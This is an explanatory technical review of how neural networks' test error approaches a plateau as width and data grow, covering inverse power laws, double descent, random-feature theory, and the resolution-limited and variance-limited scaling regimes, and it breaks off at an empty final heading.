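# How test error scales with network width and training-set size, and whether it converges as an inverse power law

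## Test error, network width and inverse power laws

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training tunes the weights until the function gives roughly the right outputs for a set of examples. The network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. Wider networks usually make fewer errors on new data, and with everything else fixed, the error tends to approach a limit as the width grows. In some simple models, theorists can calculate that the gap between the error and this limit shrinks as one over the width. Measurements do not all agree on whether real networks follow the same law.

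### One small network

Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, and the researchers reduced each image to ten numbers. These numbers pass through five hidden layers between the input and the output, each with the same number of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network outputs a single number, whose sign gives the prediction.

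The width, w, is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, width is the number of channels, roughly the number of different filters in a layer. In a language model, it is the embedding dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word). The parameter count, N, is the number of trained weights, including the constants. The training-set size, D, is the number of training examples, 10,000 images in this case. For a language model, D is the number of training tokens.

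Training error is the error on those 10,000 images. Test error is the error on data not used in training, and Geiger and colleagues measured it on 50,000 further images. Both can be measured in several ways. The misclassification rate is the share of wrong guesses. Squared error is the average squared difference between the output and the right answer. Cross-entropy, the usual measure for language models, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. A law that holds for one of these measures does not necessarily hold for the others.

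Counting the weights of the odd-even network shows how N depends on w. The ten inputs need 10w weights to reach the first hidden layer. Each of the four links between neighbouring hidden layers needs w × w weights, the output needs another w, and the constants add 5w + 1. The total is

N = 4w² + 16w + 1.

The network has 41,601 parameters at a width of 100 and 163,201 at a width of 200, which is 3.9 times as many. The squared term soon dominates, so at fixed depth the parameter count N grows as w². Networks with a single hidden layer are an exception, because they have no w × w weight matrix. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained such a network, with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. It has 795w + 10 parameters, so its parameter count grows linearly with width.

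Some papers plot error against w and others against N, so their exponents can't be compared directly. If N grows as w², then w grows as the square root of N, and a gap that shrinks as 1/w also shrinks as N^(−1/2). An exponent measured against N therefore has to be doubled before comparing it with one measured against w. Otherwise, the exponents from two experiments that agree will appear to differ by a factor of two.

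### A power law with a plateau

The form that most of the literature fits to such curves is

error = plateau + c / w^a.

As a network's width grows with everything else fixed, its test error approaches a value called the plateau. The gap between the error and the plateau follows an inverse power law, c/width^a, where c is a constant and a is the exponent. If a = 1, doubling the width halves the gap. If a = 1/2, halving the gap takes four times the width, which in a deep network means sixteen times the parameters.

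The table below uses invented squared errors for a network shaped like the one above, with a plateau of 0.05, c = 2 and a = 1. The last column gives the exponent one would infer from the raw errors in that row and the next.

| Width w | Parameter count N | Gap (2/w) | Error | Exponent inferred from raw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,801 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 41,601 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
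| 200 | 163,201 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 646,401 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| 800 | 2,572,801 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 | 0.03 |
| 1,600 | 10,265,601 | 0.00125 | 0.05125 | |

The true exponent is 1 throughout, but the slope of the raw error on a log-log plot never matches it. Researchers usually look for power laws on such a plot, which puts the logarithm of the error against the logarithm of the width. Subtracting the plateau from the error leaves the gap, whose logarithm is log c − a log w, a straight line with slope −a. Without that subtraction, the slope at any point is −a multiplied by the gap's share of the total error, so the curve flattens as the gap shrinks.

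Researchers have to estimate the plateau, because nobody can train an ordinary network of infinite width, and the exponent is very sensitive to the estimate. For the rows at widths 400 and 800, subtracting 0.049 instead of the true 0.05 gives an exponent of 0.78, and subtracting 0.051 gives 1.42. An error of 2% in the plateau is therefore enough to hide the law. Geiger and colleagues ran into this problem with the odd-even task. Their theory predicted an exponent of 1/2 in N, but a direct fit of the test error gave a smaller one. They attributed part of the shortfall to the fitted plateau and the rest to a correction term that is still sizeable at the network sizes they could train.

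The plateau is also higher than the lowest error achievable on the task, because it includes errors the network makes for lack of data. Geiger and colleagues put it at a misclassification rate of 5.4% for their 10,000 images, and a larger training set would normally lower it. Studies of language models often write the law slightly differently. In the version that Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) review in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the loss is a power of N plus an "irreducible" term, assuming the training set is large enough that data are not a constraint.

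### Where the network can just fit its data

An inverse power law can describe only the wide end of the curve, because at smaller widths the error may rise as well as fall. Belkin and colleagues named the overall shape double descent. As the network grows, test error falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, often below its earlier minimum. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the smallest network size at which training can fit every training example. Researchers have since measured such peaks in many kinds of network.

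Lavie and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a curve-fitting exercise. Suppose someone fits n noisy points from a smooth curve with a sum of p polynomials of increasing degree. When p is well below n, the sum cannot pass through every point, and it smooths over the noise. When p equals n, exactly one combination passes through all the points, and it has to swing violently between them to fit the noise. When p exceeds n, infinitely many combinations fit perfectly, and gradient descent, the standard training method, finds the one with the smallest coefficients if it starts from zero. With more polynomials available, that solution can follow the underlying curve and use the high-degree terms sparingly to absorb the noise.

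In a model with one output and random features, the threshold comes at N = D. With several outputs, each example imposes several conditions, and Belkin and colleagues found the threshold of their one-hidden-layer network near D times the number of outputs. They trained it on 4,000 images in ten classes, which puts the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or a width of 50. By the same count, the threshold for ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, would be about a billion parameters. So a width far above the threshold for one dataset may be well below it for another. An exponent measured just past the peak mostly reflects how the error descends from the peak, not how it approaches the plateau.

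### Frozen and trained features

A network's features are the outputs of its last hidden layer, from which it computes its answer. In a random-feature model, the hidden layers keep their random starting weights, and training adjusts only the output weights. Freezing the five hidden layers of the odd-even network at their starting weights would turn it into such a model, with w fixed features and w trained weights (ignoring the one output constant). The parameter count N would then equal the width w, so an exponent in the width would also be the exponent in the parameter count.

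Training now amounts to linear regression, so theorists can calculate the test error precisely. Kim (2026), in *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models*, derives the leading effect of finite width on the average squared error and finds that it shrinks as 1/w. The result assumes a fixed training set and a fixed positive penalty on large weights, and in Kim's experiments the approximation loses accuracy when the penalty is too weak for the width. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) also finds a rate of one over the number of features, though by fitting lines to numerical values of its formulas. An exponent of 1 is therefore the benchmark for measurements on real networks.

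In a real network, training also changes the hidden layers, and how much it changes them depends on the constant that multiplies the network's output. If the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to correct the output, and the features stay almost the same. Researchers call this lazy training. If the constant is small, the weights have to move further and the features adapt to the task, which is called rich training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a demonstration in which a network of width 200 learns to imitate a network of three neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the wider network's weights barely move, even though the error falls. With a multiplier of 0.1, they grow and cluster around the directions of the three target neurons.

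Changing a network's width can move it between lazy training and feature learning. If the output layer's weights shrink as one over the square root of the width, as was long conventional, wider networks are lazier, and an infinitely wide one learns no features. An experimenter who varies the width under this scaling therefore also varies the amount of feature learning. If the weights instead shrink as one over the width, even an infinitely wide network learns features. The test error generally plateaus at different levels in these two infinite-width limits.

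The standard tool for the lazy case is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a measure of similarity between two inputs. The kernel is the sum, over all the weights, of the output's sensitivity to each weight at the first input times its sensitivity to that weight at the second. When the kernel is large, a training step on one input also shifts the output for the other. In a finite network, the kernel depends on the random starting weights and drifts during training. In the infinitely wide lazy limit, it is the same for every random start and stays fixed, and the network behaves like a random-feature model whose features are these sensitivities. Although there are N features, Geiger and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks as 1/w, or N to the power −1/2, rather than as 1/N, because the kernel is in effect an average over neurons. Simon and colleagues note that lazy theory often overstates how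 much data a real network needs, because it leaves out feature learning.

### Bias and initialisation variance

Two networks of the same width, trained on the same data from different random weights, end up as slightly different functions. An ensemble is a set of such networks whose outputs are averaged. Ensembles make it possible to divide the gap into two parts. Let f be the output of one network, F the average output over very many random starts, and y the right answer. For squared error,

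average of (f − y)² = (F − y)² + average of (f − F)².

The cross term drops out because f − F averages to zero. The last term is the initialisation variance, the part of the error that comes from differences between random starts. The term before it is the error of a very large ensemble, and this may still be higher than the error of an infinitely wide network. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, call the excess the "bias of narrower width"; a shorter name is finite-width bias. (Textbooks use "bias" for the whole of the ensemble's error, plateau included.) Put together,

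error = plateau + finite-width bias + initialisation variance.

In the invented table, the error at width 100 is 0.07. If a very large ensemble of such networks had an error of 0.052, the variance would be 0.018 and the finite-width bias 0.002. Averaging a finite number of networks divides the variance by that number and does not change the bias, so an ensemble of 20 would have an error of 0.0529.

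Real experiments use much the same method with more networks. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) combined 20 random initialisations with 20 random training sets, training 400 networks for each setting, so that they could separate the effect of the training data from that of initialisation. Most of the variance came from initialisation. They also subtracted each network's output before training from its output afterwards, because a lazy network otherwise keeps some of its random initial function after training, however wide it is.

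The exact split holds only for squared error. For misclassification, Geiger and colleagues argue instead that random differences between networks shift the boundary between the classes, and that the error rises with the square of the shift. Which part of the gap is larger also seems to depend on the architecture. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that average over all plausible weight settings, at widths comparable to the number of training examples. In fully connected networks, the difference from infinite width is mostly variance, while in convolutional networks the bias can also differ substantially.

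### Which exponent to expect

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two regimes with different exponents. In the variance-limited regime, either width or training-set size stays fixed while the other grows very large. If the training-set size D is fixed and a smooth infinite-width limit exists, the gap between the error and its limit shrinks as 1/w, where w is the width, whatever the dataset. In the resolution-limited regime, one of the two is effectively infinite and the other is the bottleneck. When data are unlimited and the network is too small, Bahri and colleagues picture the network as dividing the space of possible inputs into regions and making a separate prediction in each. If the data vary in d independent directions, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the exponent in the number of parameters N is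 proportional to 1/d and depends on the data. Both regimes give power laws, so a straight line on a log-log plot is not enough to tell them apart.

It is also not settled whether real networks follow this scheme. Vyas and colleagues fitted the plateau form to the training losses of networks trained on ImageNet and on Wikipedia text. The exponents in w differed between the tasks and were clearly not 1, though training losses bear only indirectly on test error. In *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026) solve a model that learns its features. They find several regimes as the parameter count varies, with exponents that depend on the structure of the target. Lavie and colleagues warn that the power-law form itself may sometimes be an artefact of fits that allow too few alternatives.

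The question is whether test error converges to its plateau as an inverse power of width, with what exponent and under which conditions, and whether that exponent matches the one predicted by random-feature theory. Anyone forecasting the gains from larger models needs to know the exponent, because it determines how many more parameters a given improvement requires. With an exponent of 1 in width, halving the gap between test error and its plateau requires four times the parameters in a deep network, and with an exponent of 1/4 it requires 256 times. The plateau matters as much, because once test error reaches it, extra width no longer helps and only more data or a different method will reduce the error further.

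## What random-feature theory predicts at and beyond the interpolation threshold

Even in ordinary linear regression, test error peaks at the interpolation threshold and follows an inverse power law beyond it. Suppose each example is a list of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance 1. Such inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction. The right answer is a fixed weighted sum of these numbers plus random noise of variance s², and the task is to estimate the weights from D examples. Least squares has a unique solution if N is below D, but if N is above D, many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squares. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights, and statisticians call this method ridgeless because it is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero.

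Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analysed the method for large problems with a fixed ratio g = N/D. The noise in the training answers adds a variance term to the squared test error:

s²g/(1 − g) when g < 1, and s²/(g − 1) when g > 1.

Both expressions go to infinity at g = 1, the interpolation threshold. Above it, the variance is 10s² at g = 1.1, s² at g = 2 and 0.1s² at g = 11. Each tenfold increase in the distance from the threshold, g − 1, reduces the variance tenfold, so the variance is an inverse power law in that distance, with exponent 1. It is not a power law in g itself, because the slope on a log-log plot against g changes from −11 at g = 1.1 to −2 at g = 2 and −1.1 at g = 11. A power law in model size fitted to points just above the threshold will therefore have an exponent well above 1.

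The peak has the same cause as in the polynomial example. When N is close to D, some combinations of the examples have inputs that almost cancel while their noise does not. Fitting that leftover noise requires very large weights. When N is far above D, such combinations are rare.

Linear regression is a poor model of a wide network in one respect, because each new parameter adds an input on which the answer depends, so the task gets harder as the model grows. Above the threshold, the fit recovers only the part of the true weights that lies in the D directions of the examples, on average a share D/N. If the squares of the true weights sum to r², the missing part adds r²(1 − 1/g) to the error. With r² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the total error is 0.6 at g = 2 and 0.92 at g = 11. As g grows, it tends to 1, the error of always answering zero. In a random-feature model, the width can grow while the task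 stays the same.

### A network with random features

Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved a formula for the squared test error of such a model. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere in d dimensions. The model has a single hidden layer of w neurons, and ridge regression fits the output weights to D training examples. The formula is exact in the limit where w, D and d go to infinity with the ratios w/d and D/d fixed. In this limit the error no longer depends on the particular draw of features and examples.

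The formula has five inputs: the ratios w/d and D/d, the ridge penalty, the ratio of the linear part of the neurons' response to the nonlinear part, and the signal-to-noise ratio. For rectified linear neurons, the kind in the odd-even network, the square of the linear-to-nonlinear ratio is about 2.75. The signal is the strength of the linear part of the target function. The target's nonlinear part counts as noise because the model cannot learn it when D is only proportional to d. Mei and Montanari checked this by simulation with 300 examples in 100 dimensions. They added one of three terms of equal strength to a linear target: random noise, a squared input or a product of two inputs. The test errors were almost identical.

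As the penalty goes to zero, the error diverges at w = D. Beyond that point it falls steadily as width increases. In the cases that Mei and Montanari plotted, the error for any fixed penalty was lowest at widths far above D, and the best combination of width and penalty always had infinite width.

Very noisy data are an exception. For rectified linear neurons, three examples per input dimension, a signal of strength 1 and a penalty approaching zero, the formula gives an error of 0.03 + 0.32s² at infinite width, where s² is the noise variance. A model with no features has an error of 1, so it beats the infinitely wide model once the noise variance exceeds about 3. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) found further exceptions when they averaged several networks trained on a small, noisy dataset, where the best width was below the interpolation threshold.

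### The approach to the plateau

Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023), in *More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, give a more general formula, which does not require isotropic inputs. They break the target function into patterns, the natural components of the infinitely wide model's kernel. Pattern i has a strength λ_i in the kernel and a size v_i² in the target. Its learnability,

L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + γ),

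is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how much of the pattern the model captures. The cutoff γ falls as features or examples are added. The learnabilities can sum to no more than the smaller of w and D, and with no penalty they sum to exactly that. A model with 1,000 examples and 5,000 features therefore has 1,000 units of learnability to spread over the patterns, and it favours the strong ones.

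Let m be the sum of the learnabilities and q the sum of their squares. The expected squared error, including the noise in the test answers, is approximately A/B, where

A = s² + Σ(1 − L_i)v_i² − [(w − m)/(w − q)] ΣL_i(1 − L_i)v_i²

B = 1 − q/D − (m − q)²/[D(w − q)].

With no penalty and more features than examples, m equals D and the learnabilities no longer depend on the width. The formula then simplifies to

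error = plateau + (s² + u)/(w/D − 1),

where u = Σ(1 − L_i)v_i² measures how much of the target the model fails to capture. The gap is the variance term from linear regression with u added to the noise. A single expression therefore covers both the descent from the peak and the approach to the plateau. At large widths w/D − 1 is close to w/D, and the gap becomes (s² + u)D/w, an inverse power law in width with exponent 1. The law holds for any set of pattern strengths, although the strengths, which often follow a power law of their own, determine how the plateau and u change with D.

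Mei and Montanari's formula reduces to the same form. In the example with rectified linear neurons and three examples per input dimension, u is 0.145. With a noise variance of 0.1, and leaving out the noise in the test answers, the error is

0.060 + 0.245/(w/D − 1).

The distance from the plateau therefore depends on the ratio of width to data. If D doubles and u barely changes, the width has to double too for the distance to stay the same.

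*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* obtained the same exponent by numerically fitting points computed from the exact no-penalty formula, and this algebra confirms it. Such fits are more reliable than fits to experimental data because the points have no sampling noise and the plateau is known exactly.

With a fixed positive penalty, the simple expression no longer holds exactly, but the leading term of the gap is still proportional to 1/w. The model's kernel is an average over w independent features, so it differs from the infinite-width kernel by random fluctuations of order 1/√w. These fluctuations average to zero, so they change the mean error only through their squares and products, which are of order 1/w. In Kim's calculation, the correction to the test error depends on how the fluctuations in the kernel between pairs of training inputs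 correlate with the fluctuations in the kernel between training and test inputs. When Kim left out that correlation, the predicted training error was unaffected but the predicted test error was wrong.

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) shows that the exponent of the finite-width correction can differ from 1 if the random weights favour some directions over others, even when features outnumber examples.

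### Which randomness causes the peak

In these models, the features, the training inputs and the noise in the training answers are all random. Mei and Montanari counted only the effect of the noise as variance and called the rest bias. By that definition, both bias and variance diverge at the threshold. Test error therefore peaks there even when the answers contain no noise, which matters because many practical tasks are nearly noiseless.

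d'Ascoli and colleagues split the error further. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and their results matched simulations with only 200 input dimensions. As the penalty vanishes, two parts diverge as 1/(w/D − 1): the variance from the noise and the variance from the random features, which stand in for a network's initial weights. The variance from the choice of training inputs stays finite, as does the remaining bias, and both are constant above the threshold. d'Ascoli and colleagues explain the peak in noiseless data by the nonlinear part of the neurons' response. The model cannot use it to represent the target, so near the threshold it has much the same effect as noise. As the width grows, this disturbance spreads over more features and averages out.

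Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, object that such an attribution depends on the order of averaging. If the training set is held fixed, the variance over random features diverges, so initialisation appears to be the cause. If the features are held fixed, the variance over training sets diverges, so sampling appears to be the cause. They avoid the ambiguity by dividing the variance into three parts:

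- The features' own part is the variance that remains between random starts after averaging each one's predictions over many training sets.
- The data's own part is the variance that remains between training sets after averaging over many random starts.
- The interaction is everything left over.

Only the interaction between the random features and the training set diverges, so the peak comes from an unfavorable combination of the two rather than from either alone. Adlam and Pennington also split this interaction into parts with and without label noise. Both parts diverge, so label noise makes the peak worse but is not necessary for it.

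Averaging over either source of randomness therefore suppresses the peak. An ensemble of K networks with different random features, trained on the same examples, divides the interaction by K, as does averaging over K independent training sets, a form of bagging. In Adlam and Pennington's calculations, ensembling was usually more efficient at small widths and bagging at large widths. However, this form of bagging needs fresh data for every training set, while ensembling needs only more computation.

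D'Ascoli and colleagues found that, above the threshold, an infinitely large ensemble with no penalty has the same error as an infinitely wide network, whatever the width of its members. Finite width therefore adds no bias there, and the entire gap between a single finite-width network and an infinitely wide one is initialisation variance, meaning the variance between random starts on the same noisy training set. Below the threshold, a large ensemble of narrow networks behaves like an infinitely wide network with a heavier penalty, and averaging cannot remove the bias that the extra penalty causes.

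To test whether the ensemble curve is flat in real networks, as the theory predicts, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. With very lazy training, the misclassification rate of a 20-network ensemble was roughly flat above the threshold. With less lazy training, it dipped near the threshold and then rose, so the random-feature explanation of the gap had already begun to fail.

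An ensemble of two networks has as many features as one network of twice the width, but their test errors can differ. If doubling the width brings the network closer to the error peak at the interpolation threshold, the ensemble does better. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that the wider network does better when the training set is very large. The difference is small when the features far outnumber the input dimensions.

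### What a tuned penalty does

A ridge penalty suppresses the peak more directly. The weights become enormous near the threshold because the model fits small remnants of noise, and the penalty on such weights exceeds the training error they remove. The table gives the squared errors that the formulas predict for the earlier example, measured against noise-free answers. The example uses rectified linear neurons, three examples per input dimension, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1.

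| Features per example (w/D) | One network, no penalty | Ensemble of 10, no penalty | One network, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 2.51 | 0.305 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.305 | 0.084 | 0.19 |
| 11 | 0.084 | 0.062 | 0.084 |
| no limit | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

At the threshold, the best penalty reduces the error from infinity to 0.30, about the same as that of an unpenalised network twice as wide. At w = 11D, the best penalty is zero, so tuning gains nothing. Tuning also changes the exponent an experimenter would measure. Between w = 2D and w = 11D, the gap to the plateau falls with an apparent exponent of 1.35 without a penalty and about 1.0 with the best one. The exponent is larger without a penalty because the error is still falling from its peak over that range, and tuning removes the peak.

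Simon and colleagues prove from their formula that, with the best penalty at each size, the error always falls as features or examples are added. Suppose the width increases and the experimenter adjusts the penalty to keep the cutoff γ, and therefore all the learnabilities, the same. A shrinks, because m is larger than q and so the term subtracted in A grows. B also grows, so A/B and the error both fall. The best penalty for the wider network must do at least as well as this one. The same argument works for extra examples, which leave A unchanged and increase B. The result holds for any target function, but only if the penalty is tuned at each size; with a small fixed penalty, the peak remains.

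The best ridge penalty can be zero even when the answers are noisy, which Mei and Montanari explain by what they call self-induced regularisation. In a very wide model, the nonlinear part of the neurons' response increases the kernel's value between an input and itself while adding little between different inputs. A ridge penalty has the same effect, so the model behaves as if it already had one. If this built-in penalty is larger than the noise warrants, adding to it increases test error. At very large width, the best penalty is zero when the signal-to-noise ratio is above a critical value. Their expression for this value simplifies to the squared ratio of the linear to the nonlinear response, which is about 2.75 for rectified linear neurons. The signal-to-noise ratio in the table's example is 10.

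### Assumptions that real data break

Of Mei and Montanari's assumptions, isotropic inputs are the furthest from real data, and they severely limit what a random-feature model can learn. According to earlier results cited in the paper, an infinitely wide model with d-dimensional inputs needs more than about d² examples to learn the quadratic part of a target, and more than about d³ to learn the cubic part. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 784² is about 615,000, so if the pixels were isotropic, MNIST's 60,000 training images would be enough to learn only a linear function of them. In real images, most of the variation lies in far fewer directions than there are pixels, so the number of pixels is a poor guide to the amount of data needed.

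The limit in which w, D and d grow in proportion is also a special case. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) covers widths and training sets that grow as different powers of d. The error is the infinite-width error for D examples when w is far above D, and the error of the best fit with w features when w is far below D. The first case agrees with the picture of a plateau set by the data, but the result describes only the leading behaviour, so it gives no exponent for the remaining gap.

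The formula of Simon and colleagues allows for anisotropic data but makes a different assumption, that the patterns' values on a random input are independent Gaussian variables. This is not strictly true, because all the patterns are functions of the same input. But many calculations with large random matrices give the same answer whatever the detailed distribution of the entries, and Simon and colleagues found excellent agreement between their predictions and random-feature experiments on real data.

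Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, need much weaker assumptions about the data distribution. Their formula uses kernel matrices computed from the actual training and test inputs, so it does not require a statistical model of images. Each random projection supplies two features, its sine and its cosine, so the peak comes when there are half as many projections as examples, which is again w = D. The theory closely matched results on several real datasets, including MNIST images of threes and sevens. This is good evidence that the peak's location does not depend on Gaussian data, although Liao et al. did not use the formula to measure an exponent at large width.

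These formulas are also all for squared error, whereas most practical image tasks are classification tasks. d'Ascoli and colleagues note that the error diverges differently at the threshold in classification problems. A misclassification rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot follow the 1/(w/D − 1) law all the way up to the peak. The formulas also assume that the features are independent random draws. This assumption fails in a lazily trained deep network because weights attached to the same neuron have related sensitivities. The 1/w law therefore has to be checked against measurements of error at different widths.

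## What random-feature theory predicts for data with a power-law spectrum

At large width w, the gap between a random-feature model's test error and its plateau shrinks as 1/w, whatever the eigenvalues of its kernel. When the model has plenty of data but too few features, the eigenvalues determine the exponent with which error falls as width grows. For real images, the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law.

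### The spectrum of real images

The pattern strengths come from the feature covariance, a table with one row and one column per feature. For features with mean zero, the entry in row i and column j is the average of feature i times feature j over all inputs. One can always recombine the features into uncorrelated ones, which are the patterns of the previous section. Their variances are the eigenvalues of the table, and eigenvalue λ_i is the strength of pattern i. The ranked list of eigenvalues is the spectrum. For example, two features with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 have eigenvalues 1.9 (for their scaled sum) and 0.1 (for their scaled difference).

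Photographs have a very uneven pixel spectrum because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so broad areas of light and dark account for most of the variance. Photographs also show objects of all sizes, with no scale standing out, so the variance of a pattern falls roughly as a power of f, the number of waves across the image. An image has about f² patterns with up to f waves, so if the variance falls as f^(−2.6), the i-th largest eigenvalue falls as i^(−1.3). For CIFAR-10, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, measured exponents of 1.29 over the first 100 eigenvalues and 1.35 over ranks 11 to 200. Theorists often write the exponent as 1 + a, because an infinite list of such eigenvalues has a finite sum only if a is positive. For these pixels, a is about 0.3.

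A random hidden layer largely preserves the exponent of the data's power-law spectrum. Paquette and colleagues proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for Gaussian inputs, Gaussian random weights and polynomial activations. Their simulations suggest the same holds for ReLU activations and for CIFAR-10 images.

The logarithmic factors still make it difficult to measure a. When the inputs had a true exponent of 1.31, the fitted slopes after a quadratic or cubic response were only 1.06 to 1.17, which would put a between 0.06 and 0.17 instead of at 0.31. Simon and colleagues found a separate problem with finite samples. On a synthetic task with known exponents, a direct fit to the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix gave the wrong exponent. They had more success inferring it from how fast the learnability cutoff γ falls as examples are added. With unlimited width and no penalty, γ falls as D^−(1+a).

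### The unlearned tail

Bahri and colleagues derive the resolution-limited exponent for a target that mixes all the patterns with random weights of the same typical size. Pattern i then contributes λ_i to the variance of the target. With unlimited data and w features, a model can at best capture the w strongest patterns. Its squared error is the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, which is close to the area under the curve x^−(1+a) beyond x = w:

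λ_(w+1) + λ_(w+2) + … ≈ w^(−a)/a.

If a = 0.5, the tail is 2/√w, which is 0.2 at a width of 100 and 0.1 at a width of 400. A model that always predicts zero has an error of 2.61, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Random features do worse than this ideal because each one mixes all the patterns. With unlimited data and noise-free answers, the formula of Simon and colleagues reduces to Σ(1 − L_i)v_i², where the learnabilities L_i sum to the width w. For the target of Bahri and colleagues, v_i² = λ_i, so the error is γw. When a = 0.5, this is about 3.76/√w, which gives 0.37 at width 100 and 0.19 at width 400. The mixing nearly doubles the ideal error but leaves the exponent at a.

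### Four regimes and one formula

Suppose instead that the model has unlimited features, D noise-free examples and no penalty. The same formula then gives an error of γD, with learnabilities that sum to D. A model with 400 features and unlimited examples therefore has the same predicted error as one with 400 examples and unlimited features. Bahri and colleagues call this symmetry a duality. Limiting either the features or the examples restricts the number of directions available to the model, and exchanging the two turns one error formula into the other.

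When both are finite, the formula becomes

error = E(smaller)/(1 − smaller/larger),

where "smaller" and "larger" refer to w and D, and E(n) is the error with n of one and an unlimited supply of the other. The table gives the predictions for a = 0.5.

| Width w | Error with 400 examples | Error with unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 400 | infinite | 0.19 |
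| 1,600 | 0.25 | 0.094 |
| 6,400 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| no limit | 0.19 | 0 |

Bahri and colleagues' four regimes describe how error changes in each of this formula's two limits as either the number of features or the number of examples varies.

| Sizes | What grows | What shrinks | Exponent | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w far below D | width | the error | a | resolution-limited |
| D far below w | data | the error | a | resolution-limited |
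| w far above D | width | the gap to the plateau | 1 | variance-limited |
| D far above w | data | the gap to the plateau | 1 | variance-limited |

The first and last rows describe the same models, as do the second and third. Atanasov and colleagues stress this point in their work on high-dimensional regression. At any size, error falls with a resolution-limited exponent in the scarcer quantity and a variance-limited exponent in the more plentiful one. Adding either examples or features can improve a model with 400 examples and 6,400 features, but adding features can reduce its error by only about 0.01.

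The interpolation peak raises the apparent exponent at widths above the peak, as in the earlier examples, and lowers it at widths below it. With 400 training examples, the error falls between widths 25 and 100 with an apparent exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.5, because the curve is already bending upwards towards the peak.

### The dimension of the data

The value of a depends on d, the number of independent directions in which the data vary. This is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie (the data manifold), not the number of pixels. A smooth similarity function (kernel) gives little strength to fine patterns, and the number of wave patterns up to fineness f grows as f^d. If the kernel has t continuous derivatives, the strength of these patterns falls at least as fast as f^−(d+t), so the ranked eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^−(1+t/d). Bahri and colleagues assume that the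 eigenvalues of typical kernels fall no faster than this bound requires, which makes a equal to t/d.

*Precision Machine Learning* treats a network of rectified linear neurons as dividing its inputs into regions and making a separate linear fit in each. A linear fit misses the curvature of the target, so its error grows as the square of the region's width and its squared error as the fourth power. In d dimensions, a network with N parameters has regions about N^(−1/d) wide, so its squared error scales as N^(−4/d). Bahri and colleagues found exponents close to 4/d in networks trained on synthetic data of known dimension, but a less clear relationship on standard image datasets.

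### Tests on real images

To test the four regimes, Bahri and colleagues built features from randomly initialised ReLU networks and fed them MNIST digits. They pooled the pixels into blocks of various sizes to change the spectrum of the data without changing the method. The targets were a random linear combination of the features, and they trained each model to convergence on squared error. All four regimes appeared, and the variance-limited exponents were close to 1 at every pool size. The resolution-limited exponents varied with the pooling, and those for width and data both agreed with the value of a from the spectrum.

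This is good evidence for the derivation, but it comes from real images with synthetic labels. Those labels were designed to spread evenly over the features, which real labels may not do. When Bahri and colleagues compared the two kinds of labels on CIFAR-10, models with fixed features had larger scaling exponents on the synthetic ones. The real labels were spread roughly evenly only over the features of a well-performing convolutional kernel and those of a trained network.

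Bahri and colleagues also tested real labels with fixed features from EfficientNet-B5, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They fitted only the output weights, using random subsets of the features and of the CIFAR-10 training images. The four regimes appeared again, and the curve of error against the number of features matched the curve against the number of examples. With a small fixed penalty, however, the variance-limited exponents differed from 1. They suspect that the interpolation peak interfered with the fit.

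### Targets that are easier or harder than the kernel expects

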